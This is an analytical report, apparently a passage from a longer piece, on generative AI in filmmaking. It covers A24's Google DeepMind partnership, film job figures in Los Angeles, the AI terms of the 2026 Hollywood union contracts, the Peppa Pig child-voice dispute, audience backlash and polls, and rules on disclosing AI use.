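Rough animation and masks give a director the most control, because the director makes the important choices first and can check whether the model's output matches them. Fine-tuning gives the same control over a film's visual style when the artist whose pictures are used takes part, as Xin did. But it works with anyone's pictures, so a studio could also use it to make more images in an artist's style without involving the artist.

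A director can use a storyboard tool as another way to explore a scene, but if everyone treats the generated details as instructions, the cinematographer and the designer can lose the chance to decide those details themselves. The risk seems manageable, since people can discuss a drawing and throw it away.

Directors give up the most control when they use text prompts alone. Choosing among the results still gives them real control, but it is closer to selecting shots than directing them. *Map2Video* describes this experience among five filmmakers who worked with the research team. Camera movements often turned into generic angles, even when the filmmakers supplied reference images and detailed prompts. To hide inconsistencies between shots, some chose simple backgrounds, blurred the background or cut to close-ups.

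In those cases the tool shaped the film even though no one at a technology company interfered. A director who wanted a wide shot of a crowded room, but settled for a face against a plain wall because the tool kept changing the room, gave up a creative decision. A24's promise that filmmakers keep full creative control would not prevent that. Better tools might prevent it, and so would the freedom to film a real room instead.

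The Sphere project raises a different problem, because better technology makes finished films easier to change. Even if a model could generate Uncle Henry's reactions perfectly, they would still not be the choices of the 1939 filmmakers. To guard against such changes, directors with final say over an edit would need contracts that also cover extended shots and generated performances.

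## What happens to film jobs and union contracts

Scott Belsky says A24 isn't trying to make films cheaper or faster, but other studios are, and they could buy whatever A24 and DeepMind invent. There are two common predictions about what such tools will do to paid work. Pessimists expect each film to need fewer hours of labour. Optimists expect studios to spend the savings on more films, which would create new work. Both could be right, because the total depends on two numbers:

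total paid hours = number of films × paid hours per film

If new tools cut the paid hours each film takes by a fifth, a studio has to make a quarter more films to keep total hours the same. If they cut the hours by half, it has to make twice as many. For example, a studio that makes ten films a year at 50,000 hours each pays for 500,000 hours. If each film then takes 40,000 hours, the studio pays for 400,000 hours to make ten films and 480,000 to make twelve. It would have to make thirteen before workers as a group gained any hours.

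One trade can also lose much of its work even as total hours rise. Suppose storyboard artists used to spend 400 hours on each film and now spend 100. With thirteen films, the studio pays for 20,000 more hours overall, but storyboard hours fall from 4,000 to 1,300. The studio would have to make forty films a year to give its storyboard artists as much work as before.

LAist describes how a producer could replace a team of storyboard artists with one person who curates what an AI tool draws. Sam Tung, a storyboard artist on the Animation Guild's AI task force, told the outlet that image generators aren't necessarily better than human artists but are "certainly faster" and look cheaper, at least for now.

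### Film work in Los Angeles

Private employers in Los Angeles County's film and television industry provided an average of 92,454 jobs in 2025, according to a new county study reported in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026). That was about 53,000 fewer than at the 2022 peak, a drop of 36.3%. But 2022 was the height of the streaming boom, when the country produced 539 streaming series, more than twice as many as in 2019. Compared with 2019, the county's employment in the industry was down 21.3%, or about 25,000 jobs.

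Theatrical film production in Los Angeles County fell 52% between 2019 and 2025. The study attributes more than three-quarters of that drop to the county losing market share to other places, and the rest to other causes, including a decline in the number of films made anywhere. The problem is also older than generative AI. The Los Angeles County Department of Economic Opportunity's *Advancing the Resilience of the Film and Television Industry In Los Angeles* (2025) described a gradual loss of market share over decades.

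The country made 414 streaming series in 2025, up from 260 in 2019, but Los Angeles County's share fell from 34.6% to 23.6%. If those are shares of the number of series, the county had about 90 in 2019 and 98 in 2025, and would have had about 143 in 2025 if it had kept its 2019 share. Even so, it had far fewer jobs in the industry than in 2019. Shorter seasons and the decline of traditional television could explain the job losses without any effect from AI.

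Cheaper films are an exception. According to Hall, the county accounted for 12.3% of American wide releases with budgets under $20 million between 2022 and 2025, compared with 8.3% over the previous three years. Optimists hope AI will bring this kind of growth, but the growth began before the current AI tools existed, and a larger share of cheap films does not make up for losing expensive ones with big crews.

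Filming on location was still declining in 2026. *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026) gives figures from FilmLA, the nonprofit that coordinates permits in the area:

| July to September 2026 | Shoot days | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| All filming | 4,171 | −4.8% |
| Feature films | 533 | +2.1% |
| Television | 1,400 | −2.8% |
| Commercials | 562 | −15.9% |
| Online content | 556 | +16.3% |

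By the article's calculation, the total was about 38.5% below the five-year average for the quarter, whereas Fuster (2026), in *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3*, puts the gap at nearly 29%. The two figures are probably based on different averages.

Tax incentives affect where companies film. Productions with California tax credits made up 40.3% of scripted on-location filming that quarter, about double their share a year earlier, and the CBS drama *Tracker* moved from British Columbia to Los Angeles because of the credits. But moving a series from Canada to California doesn't create work for the industry as a whole, and Fuster reports that production spending was falling internationally too.

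### Separating AI from other causes

No published study appears to have measured how many film jobs AI has removed, apart from the effects of the end of the streaming boom, the 2023 strikes and production moving abroad. The early losses came too soon for AI to be their main cause. TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024* reports that 157 scripted projects shot in Los Angeles County came out in 2024, down from 228 in 2022. Crews filmed most of those 157 before Sora or Veo was widely available.

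Timing is weaker evidence about 2026, and shoot days are a poor measure of AI's effects. They count the days a crew films on location, but not how many people it employs or how long an editor works afterwards. If AI halved post-production work, the number of shoot days might not change.

Post-production workers are struggling. In September, Guzman-Lopez (2026) reported in *Hollywood editors are hurting. Can a new tax credit change things?* that a bill on the governor's desk might help editors and sound designers. The bill is meant to bring work back to California, so it would do little for an editor who had been replaced by software. Lawmakers were addressing a different cause, but that doesn't show that AI is harmless.

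Shoot days for commercials fell while those for feature films held steady. This may be because commercials don't qualify for California's film tax credits, but advertisers are also obvious customers for AI video. FilmLA's figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Much of the public argument still relies on a forecast from early 2024. Boardroom's *A24 Built Its Brand on Artists; Now It’s Betting on AI* uses it against the A24 deal, citing a survey of 300 people in the industry. Three-quarters of them said that AI had supported the elimination, reduction or consolidation of jobs at their companies. The study estimated that AI would adversely affect nearly 204,000 positions within three years, with sound engineers, voice actors, concept artists and entry-level workers among the most exposed. That total includes games and music. For film, television and animation alone,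 the economist Adam Fowler estimated that more than 100,000 of 550,000 jobs nationwide would be disrupted by 2026 (BusinessLive, 2024).

The three years are nearly over, and no one can yet say whether the forecast was right. A job could count as "disrupted" even if the artist learned to use an image generator and stayed employed. Los Angeles alone has lost tens of thousands of jobs since 2022, but those losses don't confirm the forecast because they have other known causes. Fowler's firm, CVL Economics, also worked on the November county study, which attributes most of the fall in film production to lost market share.

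Mergers will make any effect of AI on jobs harder to identify. *4,500 LA Film, TV Jobs at Risk in Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger* (2026) estimates how many jobs in the county are at risk in the three years after the companies combine. Hall's estimate for Greater Los Angeles is lower, at about 2,495, and may leave out jobs at suppliers. If the merged company lays off artists and also buys AI tools, the tools could have led to the layoffs, the layoffs could have led the company to buy the tools, or the two could be unrelated.

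Payroll records probably contain better evidence. Employers pay into the Hollywood crews' pension and health plans for every hour worked, so researchers could compare the hours of storyboard artists, visual effects workers and editors on similar films made with and without AI. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Netflix reported that AI halved the time and money needed for 17 minutes of a documentary, which supports the prediction that each film will take fewer hours of work, but it hasn't said what happened to the people who would have done the rest of the work.

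### What the 2026 contracts say about AI

The unions of Hollywood writers, actors and directors signed new four-year contracts in 2026 with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the major studios. None of the contracts bans AI. Their AI terms mostly regulate who must consent, who gets paid and what a studio has to disclose. Some of their other rules protect jobs. For example, according to the WGA, the writers' union, its contract requires some television series to employ two writers during production besides the showrunner, who runs the series.

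The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won its main AI terms in 2023 after a 148-day strike (Reynolds, 2023, *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*). Under those terms, a studio can't treat AI as a writer or force a writer to use it, and must tell writers when material it gives them came from AI. The WGA says the 2026 contract keeps all of these protections. The contract also requires written notice when a company licenses scripts, or the films made from them, to train a commercial AI system. Members approved it in April with 90.38% in favour (WGA, 2026).

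**Directors.** The new agreement between the studios and the DGA, the directors' union, renews a rule that a person must do its members' work and adds one that gives directors control over AI-generated footage (DGA, 2026). Studios will also pay for a programme to improve members' AI skills. As with the writers, studios must tell the union if they license a director's work to train a generative system, the Miami Herald reported. Members ratified the agreement by 26 June, four days after Google announced its investment in A24.

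The contract of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, has the most detailed AI terms because AI can copy an actor's face and voice. *SAG-AFTRA Members ‘Overwhelmingly Approve’ 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Contract Agreement* (2026) reports that 91.42% of voters approved the contract, though fewer than one in five members voted.

A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a real performer. Under the 2023 contract, studios generally needed an actor's consent to use one, but there were gaps. Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes how the new contract closes several of them:

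- A studio can now make a replica from ordinary footage without scanning the actor. Such a replica gets the same protection as one made from a scan.
- Studios could already alter a performance without further consent if they stayed within what was "scripted". That now means only a script the actor received by the last day they performed the scene, so a studio can't write new lines later and have the replica speak them.
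- If a studio uses a replica that it didn't create, such as one the actor already owned, it must pay at least the minimum daily rate. It must also pay residuals, the fees for later showings, where a live actor would have earned them.
- For films that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027, a studio needs consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language. The old contract allowed this without consent.

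Studios also can't use replicas to get around a strike when an actor's consent is required and the actor could have refused to work. A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for these protections unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the same duties.

The contract defines a synthetic performer as an AI-generated figure that looks like a real actor but isn't a copy of any particular person. The studio hired nobody for the role, and no human provides the voice. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" that caused an outcry in 2025.

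Studios say they don't intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. A studio that wants to do so has to go through several steps, which TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* describes:

1. The studio notifies the union and bargains over the proposed use.
2. It must show that the synthetic adds significant value compared with a human actor and also with a digital replica of one. If a stunt is too dangerous, for instance, the union can ask why the studio doesn't use a replica of a stunt performer, who would get paid.
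3. If they can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than an actor would have earned.

The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Saving money seems to add value for the studio rather than the film, but an arbitrator could decide otherwise. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the uncertainty itself will deter studios.

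That may work on an ordinary production, where a month's delay is expensive. It would do less to stop a studio that planned a synthetic character from the start. The industry had expected the union to ask for a simpler deterrent, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax", which would have required producers to pay a human actor's equivalent earnings into a fund. Two studio sources told TheWrap that studios would not accept this because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

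### Notice of training is not consent

After the 2023 negotiations, SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* told members that no guild had won a right of express consent over AI training. The 2026 contracts still don't include that right. All three unions get notice when a studio licenses members' work to train a commercial system. The writers and actors can also ask to discuss payment, but the studio doesn't have to agree to pay.

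The actors' version applies only when an outside company pays a studio for a licence to train a "public-facing, commercially-available" generative system on the performances. That leaves out much of what studios do. Disney's models from Adobe are private, and Netflix needs no outside licence because it owns InterPositive. Lionsgate's custom Runway model would probably have been exempt too, at least while Lionsgate was its only user.

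### What would apply to an A24 storyboard tool

A24 was not a member of the studios' alliance in 2023, when the actors' union let some A24 films keep shooting during the strike under interim agreements. Independent companies usually sign the union contracts film by film, so the 2026 terms should apply to an A24 production that hires union members. How much those terms would affect the storyboard application that A24 Labs is building depends on how people use it.

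| Use of the tool | Terms that probably apply |
|---|---|
| A director uploads script pages to plan a scene | None, unless A24 also licenses the script for training a commercial model |
| The tool draws an invented character | None while the drawing is only a plan |
| The tool draws a recognisable actor | Probably none for a private storyboard; replica rules if the likeness appears in the film |
| A generated shot goes into the film | The director's control over AI footage, plus replica or synthetic rules if it shows a person |
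| A24 licenses finished films to Google for training | Notice to all three unions if the model is commercial |
| One storyboard artist does the work of three | None of the 2026 contracts |

The last case is the most likely source of job losses, and the contracts in the news don't cover it. Storyboard artists on live-action films belong to the Art Directors Guild, part of the crew union IATSE. IATSE's current contract, agreed in 2024, runs until 31 July 2027. It provides for discussions about AI and bars employers from making crew members write prompts if that would displace another covered worker. But it does not stop a studio from using AI, and it would be hard to show that a particular prompt displaced a particular artist if the studio had never advertised the job.

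Crew unions will have their next main chance to bargain over AI in 2027. They could ask for a minimum number of artists on each film, or for an artist rather than a producer to operate any tool that makes storyboards. Requiring an artist to operate the tool would be a small concession for A24 if Belsky is right that good tools need artists. It would protect at least one job per film, but not the rest of the team.

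None of the main guilds appears to have commented on the A24 deal, though that doesn't mean they approve of it. Gizmodo reported that the actors' and writers' unions both responded publicly when Disney announced its agreement with OpenAI. That deal licensed famous characters, whereas A24 has reportedly licensed nothing. The guilds may also have been busy with their own contracts, since the directors were still voting that week.

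The Art Directors Guild condemned Martin Scorsese for promoting AI storyboards earlier in June. In a statement quoted in TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support*, the guild said these tools were built on work "likely stolen" from its members and other artists. It called the idea that AI could imitate or outshine them "a betrayal of the collaborative nature of cinema". A24's planned application does the same job as the tools Scorsese promoted, so the guild would probably object to it for the same reasons, even if every director who used it was happy with the results.

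### The *Peppa Pig* letter

The protest over child actors' voices that The Week mentioned began with the *Open Letter to Studios and Producers* (2026), from a British association of young performers' agents, dated 22 June, the day of Google's announcement. The letter says that a major studio had offered child voice actors on a long-running animated series a contract letting it use AI versions of their voices in all of the franchise's commercial products. When the agents objected, they met a "take it or leave it" attitude.

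The letter doesn't name the series or the company, but Deadline identified them as *Peppa Pig* and its owner, the toymaker Hasbro, according to eWeek's *Peppa Pig’s AI Voice Fight Raises a Bigger Question About Child Actors*. More than 900 people had signed when TheWrap covered the letter in *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts*, and the total later passed 2,000. The signers include Richard Ridings, the voice of Daddy Pig.

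Hasbro said it couldn't discuss particular contracts or negotiations. It called protecting child performers "core to who Hasbro is" and promised to use AI responsibly and transparently. It neither confirmed nor denied the clause, and didn't say whether a family could refuse it and keep the job.

Hasbro clearly has a commercial use for such rights. Axios' *Hasbro to license AI versions of Mr. Potato Head, other characters* (2026) reported that on 3 June the company announced a business licensing AI versions of its characters, with voices made by real actors and the voice company ElevenLabs. Axios doesn't name Peppa among the characters.

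A cloned voice would be especially useful for a character who never grows up. Peppa has been four years old since 2004, and at least four girls have voiced her, with a new child taking over each time one gets too old. With a good enough clone, a studio could keep using one child's voice indefinitely instead of recasting the part. The clause could therefore deprive other children of work, as well as taking control of the voice from the child who signed it.

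The agents argue that a parent's approval should never give a studio a blanket licence to clone a child's voice. They ask for any agreement involving a child's voice to be "fully exempt from all AI usage", but in closing they commit only to rejecting contracts that take a child's voice rights "indefinitely and without limits". That may leave room for a compromise, such as a licence that covers one series and ends when the child turns 18.

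The new American actors' contract would not give the agents what they want even if it applied to these British children. Its new rule on minors' replicas forbids nude or sexual depictions. For most other uses, the same consent rules apply as for adults, and a parent can usually give that consent.

Adult voice actors are fighting over similar clauses. In Germany, some have boycotted Netflix over contract terms that let it use their recordings to train AI, though Netflix told them they had misunderstood, according to The Independent. Nobody has reported a clause like Hasbro's or Netflix's in A24's contracts. An actor or agent can check for one before signing, but a storyboard artist has no contract to check if a producer uses a tool instead of hiring them.

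## How audiences respond, and whether studios disclose their use of AI

Viewers have no union to bargain for them over AI, but they can complain, cancel a membership or refuse to buy a ticket. Within a day of the Google announcement, many A24 fans were complaining loudly. One viral post, according to Dotan, read "Rest in Peace A24 2012-2026". *A24 fans respond to Google's $75 million investment* (Sundberg and Kim, 2026) describes a long thread about the investment on A24's Reddit forum.

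Some people protested under the trailer for *The Debut*, an A24 comedy directed by Jesse Eisenberg, and called on others to pirate the film. Nothing reported so far connects the film with DeepMind's tools, so the protesters were trying to punish A24 for its deal with Google, not objecting to how Eisenberg made the film.

A24 replied that it wanted a say in which tools get built, but this did not calm people down. Parker (2026), in *A24 Is Just Making Fans Angrier With Its Latest Defense Of AI*, quotes a fan who asked why artists should help shape tools "they should never have any intention of using". This objection is better than those in most of the angry posts, because someone who thinks artists should refuse generative AI altogether gains nothing from A24's influence over it.

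### Why A24 is unusually exposed

Sundberg and Kim were surprised by the backlash because Disney and Netflix had already made comparable AI deals. But A24's name plays an unusual role in selling its films. It often comes before the names of the people who made them, Landymore notes in *A24 Fans in Meltdown After It Enters AI Partnership With Google*. A 2022 blog post, *A24*, called the company probably the most widely recognised independent studio.

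Fans can also join AAA24, a paid membership. Observations on film art (2024) listed its benefits as exclusive merchandise, early access, zines and 10% off purchases. Salon argues that A24's branding has led its most loyal followers to confuse the company with the art it pays for. If so, they could feel betrayed by a purely financial decision before it affected any films.

More than half of moviegoers may have called themselves A24 fans in the studio's own data, but they must have used "fan" fairly loosely. Before *Backrooms*, the studio's best opening weekend in the United States and Canada was $25.5 million. At $13 each, that is about two million tickets, so only a tiny share of moviegoers went. A24 probably has a small group of devoted followers and many more people who recognise the logo and have liked a film or two. The online reaction mostly reflects the devoted group.

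### Whether the anger changed what people did

The call to pirate *The Debut* has not yet had a chance to affect its ticket sales, because the film's American release date is 11 December 2026, according to Rotten Tomatoes. Of 87 early reviews by critics, 90% are positive.

The A24 film *Backrooms* offers a rough test of how audiences responded, because it was still in cinemas when Google announced the deal. Its worldwide gross has since risen from about $300 million to $400.1 million, so people probably spent about $100 million on tickets after the news broke. That rules out a general boycott, but not a smaller one. Many of the later ticket buyers may never have heard of the deal, and the angriest fans had probably already seen the film. Others may have been happy to support its director, Kane Parsons, who shares their dislike of generative AI.

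Nobody appears to have published a comparison of A24's releases before and after the deal, and individual grosses vary too much to isolate the effect of a boycott. *The Drama* made $6.4 million on its first day in April, according to The Nollywood Reporter's *"The Drama" Ranks as A24's Third-Highest Opening Day Debut* (2026). Less than two months later, *Backrooms* made $38 million on its first Friday, as Dunn reported in *Box Office*. Both films opened before the Google announcement, so the almost sixfold difference can't be a reaction to it.

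If *The Debut* made $9 million but would have made $10 million without the protests, nobody could distinguish that loss from the effects of its reviews, its stars, the number of cinemas showing it or a popular film opening the same week. A better test would compare the earnings of a dozen A24 releases with forecasts made before each opened, and do the same for similar films from other independents.

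Kotaku reported that several Reddit posts in the first 24 hours showed people cancelling their AAA24 memberships. These posts are better evidence than threats to cancel, but they don't show how common cancellations were, because people who keep their memberships have little reason to post about it. A24 does not appear to have published the number of members or cancellations.

A24 probably lost little money directly. If 10,000 people each stopped paying a hypothetical $60 a year, it would lose $600,000 a year, less than 1% of what Google invested. Losing those fans could still hurt A24, since they also buy merchandise and persuade their friends to see odd films with small advertising budgets.

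**Directors.** Parsons gave the clearest refusal. When a fan on his Discord server asked about a possible *Backrooms* sequel, he replied that he was "making it very clear those resources are not to be spent on *Backrooms*", as Parker reported. Parsons added that he had no input on the investment and couldn't imagine that most directors liked it.

Parsons's refusal matters commercially because *Backrooms* is A24's biggest hit. It is also consistent with A24's description of the deal, under which directors can reportedly ignore the tools. He didn't threaten to leave the studio, and no director appears to have publicly joined the partnership or left A24 over it.

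### Polls on AI in film

The most detailed recent poll is YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025), which surveyed 1,106 American adults online from 2 to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 4 points. It asked whether 15 uses of AI by filmmakers were acceptable. The table gives 11 of them.

| Use of AI | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating subtitles | 64% | 17% | 18% |
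| Generating visual effects | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| Editing footage and assembling scenes | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Generating dialogue in a language the actors don't speak | 45% | 33% | 23% |
| Composing the score | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| Making trailers | 36% | 39% | 25% |
| Generating all visuals and sound from a human-written script | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| Writing the script | 25% | 57% | 18% |
| Re-creating dead actors | 18% | 59% | 23% |
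| Giving a human actor's role to an AI character | 18% | 65% | 17% |
| Replacing all the actors | 11% | 75% | 14% |

Most respondents accepted AI for visual effects and rejected it for acting and writing. The poll had no question about storyboards, the only use that A24 Labs has named. People might tolerate AI storyboards about as well as AI effects, since actors and a crew would still make the film. Or they might see the storyboards as drawings taken from an artist, and judge them more like an AI-generated musical score.

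Younger people were often more hostile. Among adults under 30, 49% accepted AI visual effects and 32% did not, compared with 74% and 11% of people aged 65 or over. Sixty percent of under-30s also objected to an AI film score. This may help explain the anger at A24 if its keenest fans are young, as people generally assume. But under-30s were more accepting than the oldest group of using AI to make an actor look younger. Each age group had only about 220 to 310 respondents, which makes these figures less precise.

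The poll's timing may have affected the answers about actors, because the outcry over Tilly Norwood had begun only days earlier. The wording also leaves out consent. Someone who objects to re-creating a dead actor might feel differently if the actor had agreed to it. Hindustan Times' *Hollywood is entering its AI era* (2026) mentions the AI version of Val Kilmer in *As Deep As the Grave*, which will show how people react to an actual film.

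British people were more evenly divided when YouGov asked them a general question about whether it is acceptable for filmmakers to use AI. *Do Britons care if a film uses artificial intelligence?* (Pheby, 2025) reports that 48% considered it acceptable and 39% did not. A general question reveals little, because Americans' approval ranged from 11% to 64% depending on how AI was used.

YouGov's two polls cannot confirm that audiences are turning against AI films, as the October headline of TechRadar's *Hollywood is betting big on AI movies* described, because YouGov asked different questions in different countries. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that opinion of AI in general has worsened in the United States and that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs. Opinion of AI films could worsen too, but measuring that would require repeating the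 same questions about films.

YouGov also asked Americans how an AI-generated character in a live-action film would affect their interest in watching it. The character would reduce interest for 53% and increase it for only 6%, while 26% expected no change. These are predictions, and people often watch things they say they disapprove of. The character would also put viewers off only if they knew it was AI-generated. Only 41% thought they would be able to tell, while 15% thought they wouldn't and 43% were unsure, so a studio could see good reason not to disclose its use of AI.

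### A24's earlier disputes

A24 had already angered people with AI in April 2024, when it advertised Alex Garland's *Civil War* with AI-generated posters of ruined American landmarks. Fans noticed errors, including a car with three doors and Chicago towers on the wrong side of the river. Some also complained that the posters showed scenes not in the film. Kotaku describes the response as "extremely poor".

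*Civil War* had A24's best opening up to that time, but the studio published the posters several days after the film opened, so the opening doesn't prove they were harmless. The poster episode makes A24's apparent surprise at the 2026 reaction harder to understand, though a poster is a much smaller commitment than a research partnership.

*The Brutalist*, which A24 released in the United States in December 2024, caused a dispute over the use of AI in the film itself. Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones play Hungarian characters, and some Hungarian sounds are very hard for English speakers to pronounce. The editor, Dávid Jancsó, a native Hungarian speaker, said in an interview that the production had used software from Respeecher to correct individual sounds in the actors' Hungarian dialogue. Some of the corrections used Jancsó's own voice.

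The director, Brady Corbet, replied that the performances were the actors' own and that nobody had changed their English dialogue. A separate complaint concerned AI renderings of architectural drawings. Pheby notes that the filmmakers later said artists had drawn every image in the finished film by hand.

The row came in the middle of awards season, but Brody still won the Oscar for best actor and the film won two others. YouGov's later poll suggests that this use of AI was never especially unpopular, since more people accepted AI-generated foreign dialogue than rejected it. The use in *The Brutalist* was milder, because Brody and Jones had spoken the lines themselves. Much of the trouble came from how people found out. The editor was happy to explain the work, but because the remark came during an awards campaign, it sounded like a confession.

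An even earlier A24 film, *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, caused little fuss over its use of AI. Its makers also acknowledged that AI had saved them time and money, according to Duke University. It came out in March 2022, before ChatGPT, when far fewer people had strong feelings about AI.

### Hidden AI and the case for telling audiences

Kanter's investigation for Deadline covers secret AI use in post-production, the stage after filming. Producers use AI to smooth rough edges, alter dialogue and polish visual effects, according to The Week. They were afraid to admit it in 2026, and PetaPixel had already described that fear in *Hollywood Has Embraced AI But is ‘Scared’ to Admit it Publicly* (2024).

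Some of the studios' secrecy about digital effects predates generative AI. *Pixel Perfect* (Chun, 2026) describes "beauty work", in which effects artists digitally remove wrinkles and stubble or thicken hair. Confidentiality agreements cover much of this work. A director on the series *Glee* said in 2016 that most episodes had a "pimple pass" to clear up the young cast's skin. A studio that has hidden retouching for years can easily treat AI as another tool it needn't disclose to viewers.

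The polls partly support Kanter's case for educating audiences. Most Americans accept AI visual effects, so a production that used AI only to remove the wires from a stunt would probably face little backlash for disclosing it. If the production doesn't disclose it and viewers find out, they may assume that AI wrote the script too.

David Fincher's *Cliff Booth* film shows how secrecy about AI can fail without a leak. Landymore reported that viewers noticed two people in the trailer riding a wagon backwards, apparently holding the reins of horses behind them. Bloomberg had reported in March that Fincher was using tools from InterPositive, Netflix's AI company. Without an account of what those tools did on this film, viewers can't tell an AI error from an ordinary effects error, and they may blame AI for both.

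The main argument against openness is that it can provoke the backlash studios fear. The producers of Doug Liman's new film were open about their plan to keep the performances and costumes real and use AI for the rest. They said that AI would save time rather than cut jobs. The film met so much hostility that TheWrap's *Doug Liman’s AI Film Hit a Nerve in Hollywood* asked whether it deserved the hate. Liman used AI far more extensively than a film that only repairs a shot or corrects a few vowels, so such a film may not get the same response. Cautious producers would probably still see the hostility as a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

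If only one studio discloses its AI use, viewers may wrongly conclude that the others don't use AI. Requiring every studio to disclose would remove that disadvantage, but the rule would have to define AI. Axios also found that norms are so unsettled that nobody knows how much AI use people will tolerate.

"Made with AI" would be a bad label because it could describe either a film with AI-translated subtitles or one with a synthetic lead actor. A useful credit would name the task and the result, such as "The director used generative AI to plan scenes. No generated images appear in the film." Someone like Parsons might still object, but the argument would be about what the filmmakers did.

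### Oscar rules and labelling laws

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences introduced a rule in 2025 that using generative AI neither helps nor harms a film's chances of a nomination, and that voters should consider how central a human was to the creative work. For the 2027 Oscars, which cover films from 2026, the Academy added that an acting role is eligible only if a human demonstrably performed it and consented, and that a screenplay must have a human author. The Academy can also ask filmmakers for more information about their use of AI.

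These rules bar synthetic performers from winning acting awards but would allow a film planned with AI storyboards to win best picture. Brody's performance in *The Brutalist* would probably still qualify, since he acted the whole part and software only adjusted some sounds. The Academy can ask filmmakers about their use of AI, but the rules don't require them to disclose it to the public.

European law goes further. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, meaning generated or altered pictures, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. In plainly artistic or fictional works, they need only disclose that such material exists, in a way that doesn't spoil the work, so a line in the credits might be enough. The law would probably cover a convincing AI copy of a dead actor,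 but it is less clear whether it covers a smoothed wrinkle or an invented street.

No US federal law appears to require studios to tell audiences when a film uses AI. New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers since June 2026, but it exempts advertisements for films if the performer appears in the same way in the film. The New York law would therefore allow a studio to use a synthetic actor in both a film and its trailer without labelling either.

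Studios must tell the US Copyright Office about AI-generated material when they register a film, unless the amount is trivial, because American copyright protects only human authorship. Union contracts also require studios to notify some of the people who work on a film. Neither requirement extends to viewers, and the Copyright Office's covers only material in the finished work. If an A24 director used AI to draw a storyboard and then filmed the scene with actors, these rules would not require A24 to tell the audience.
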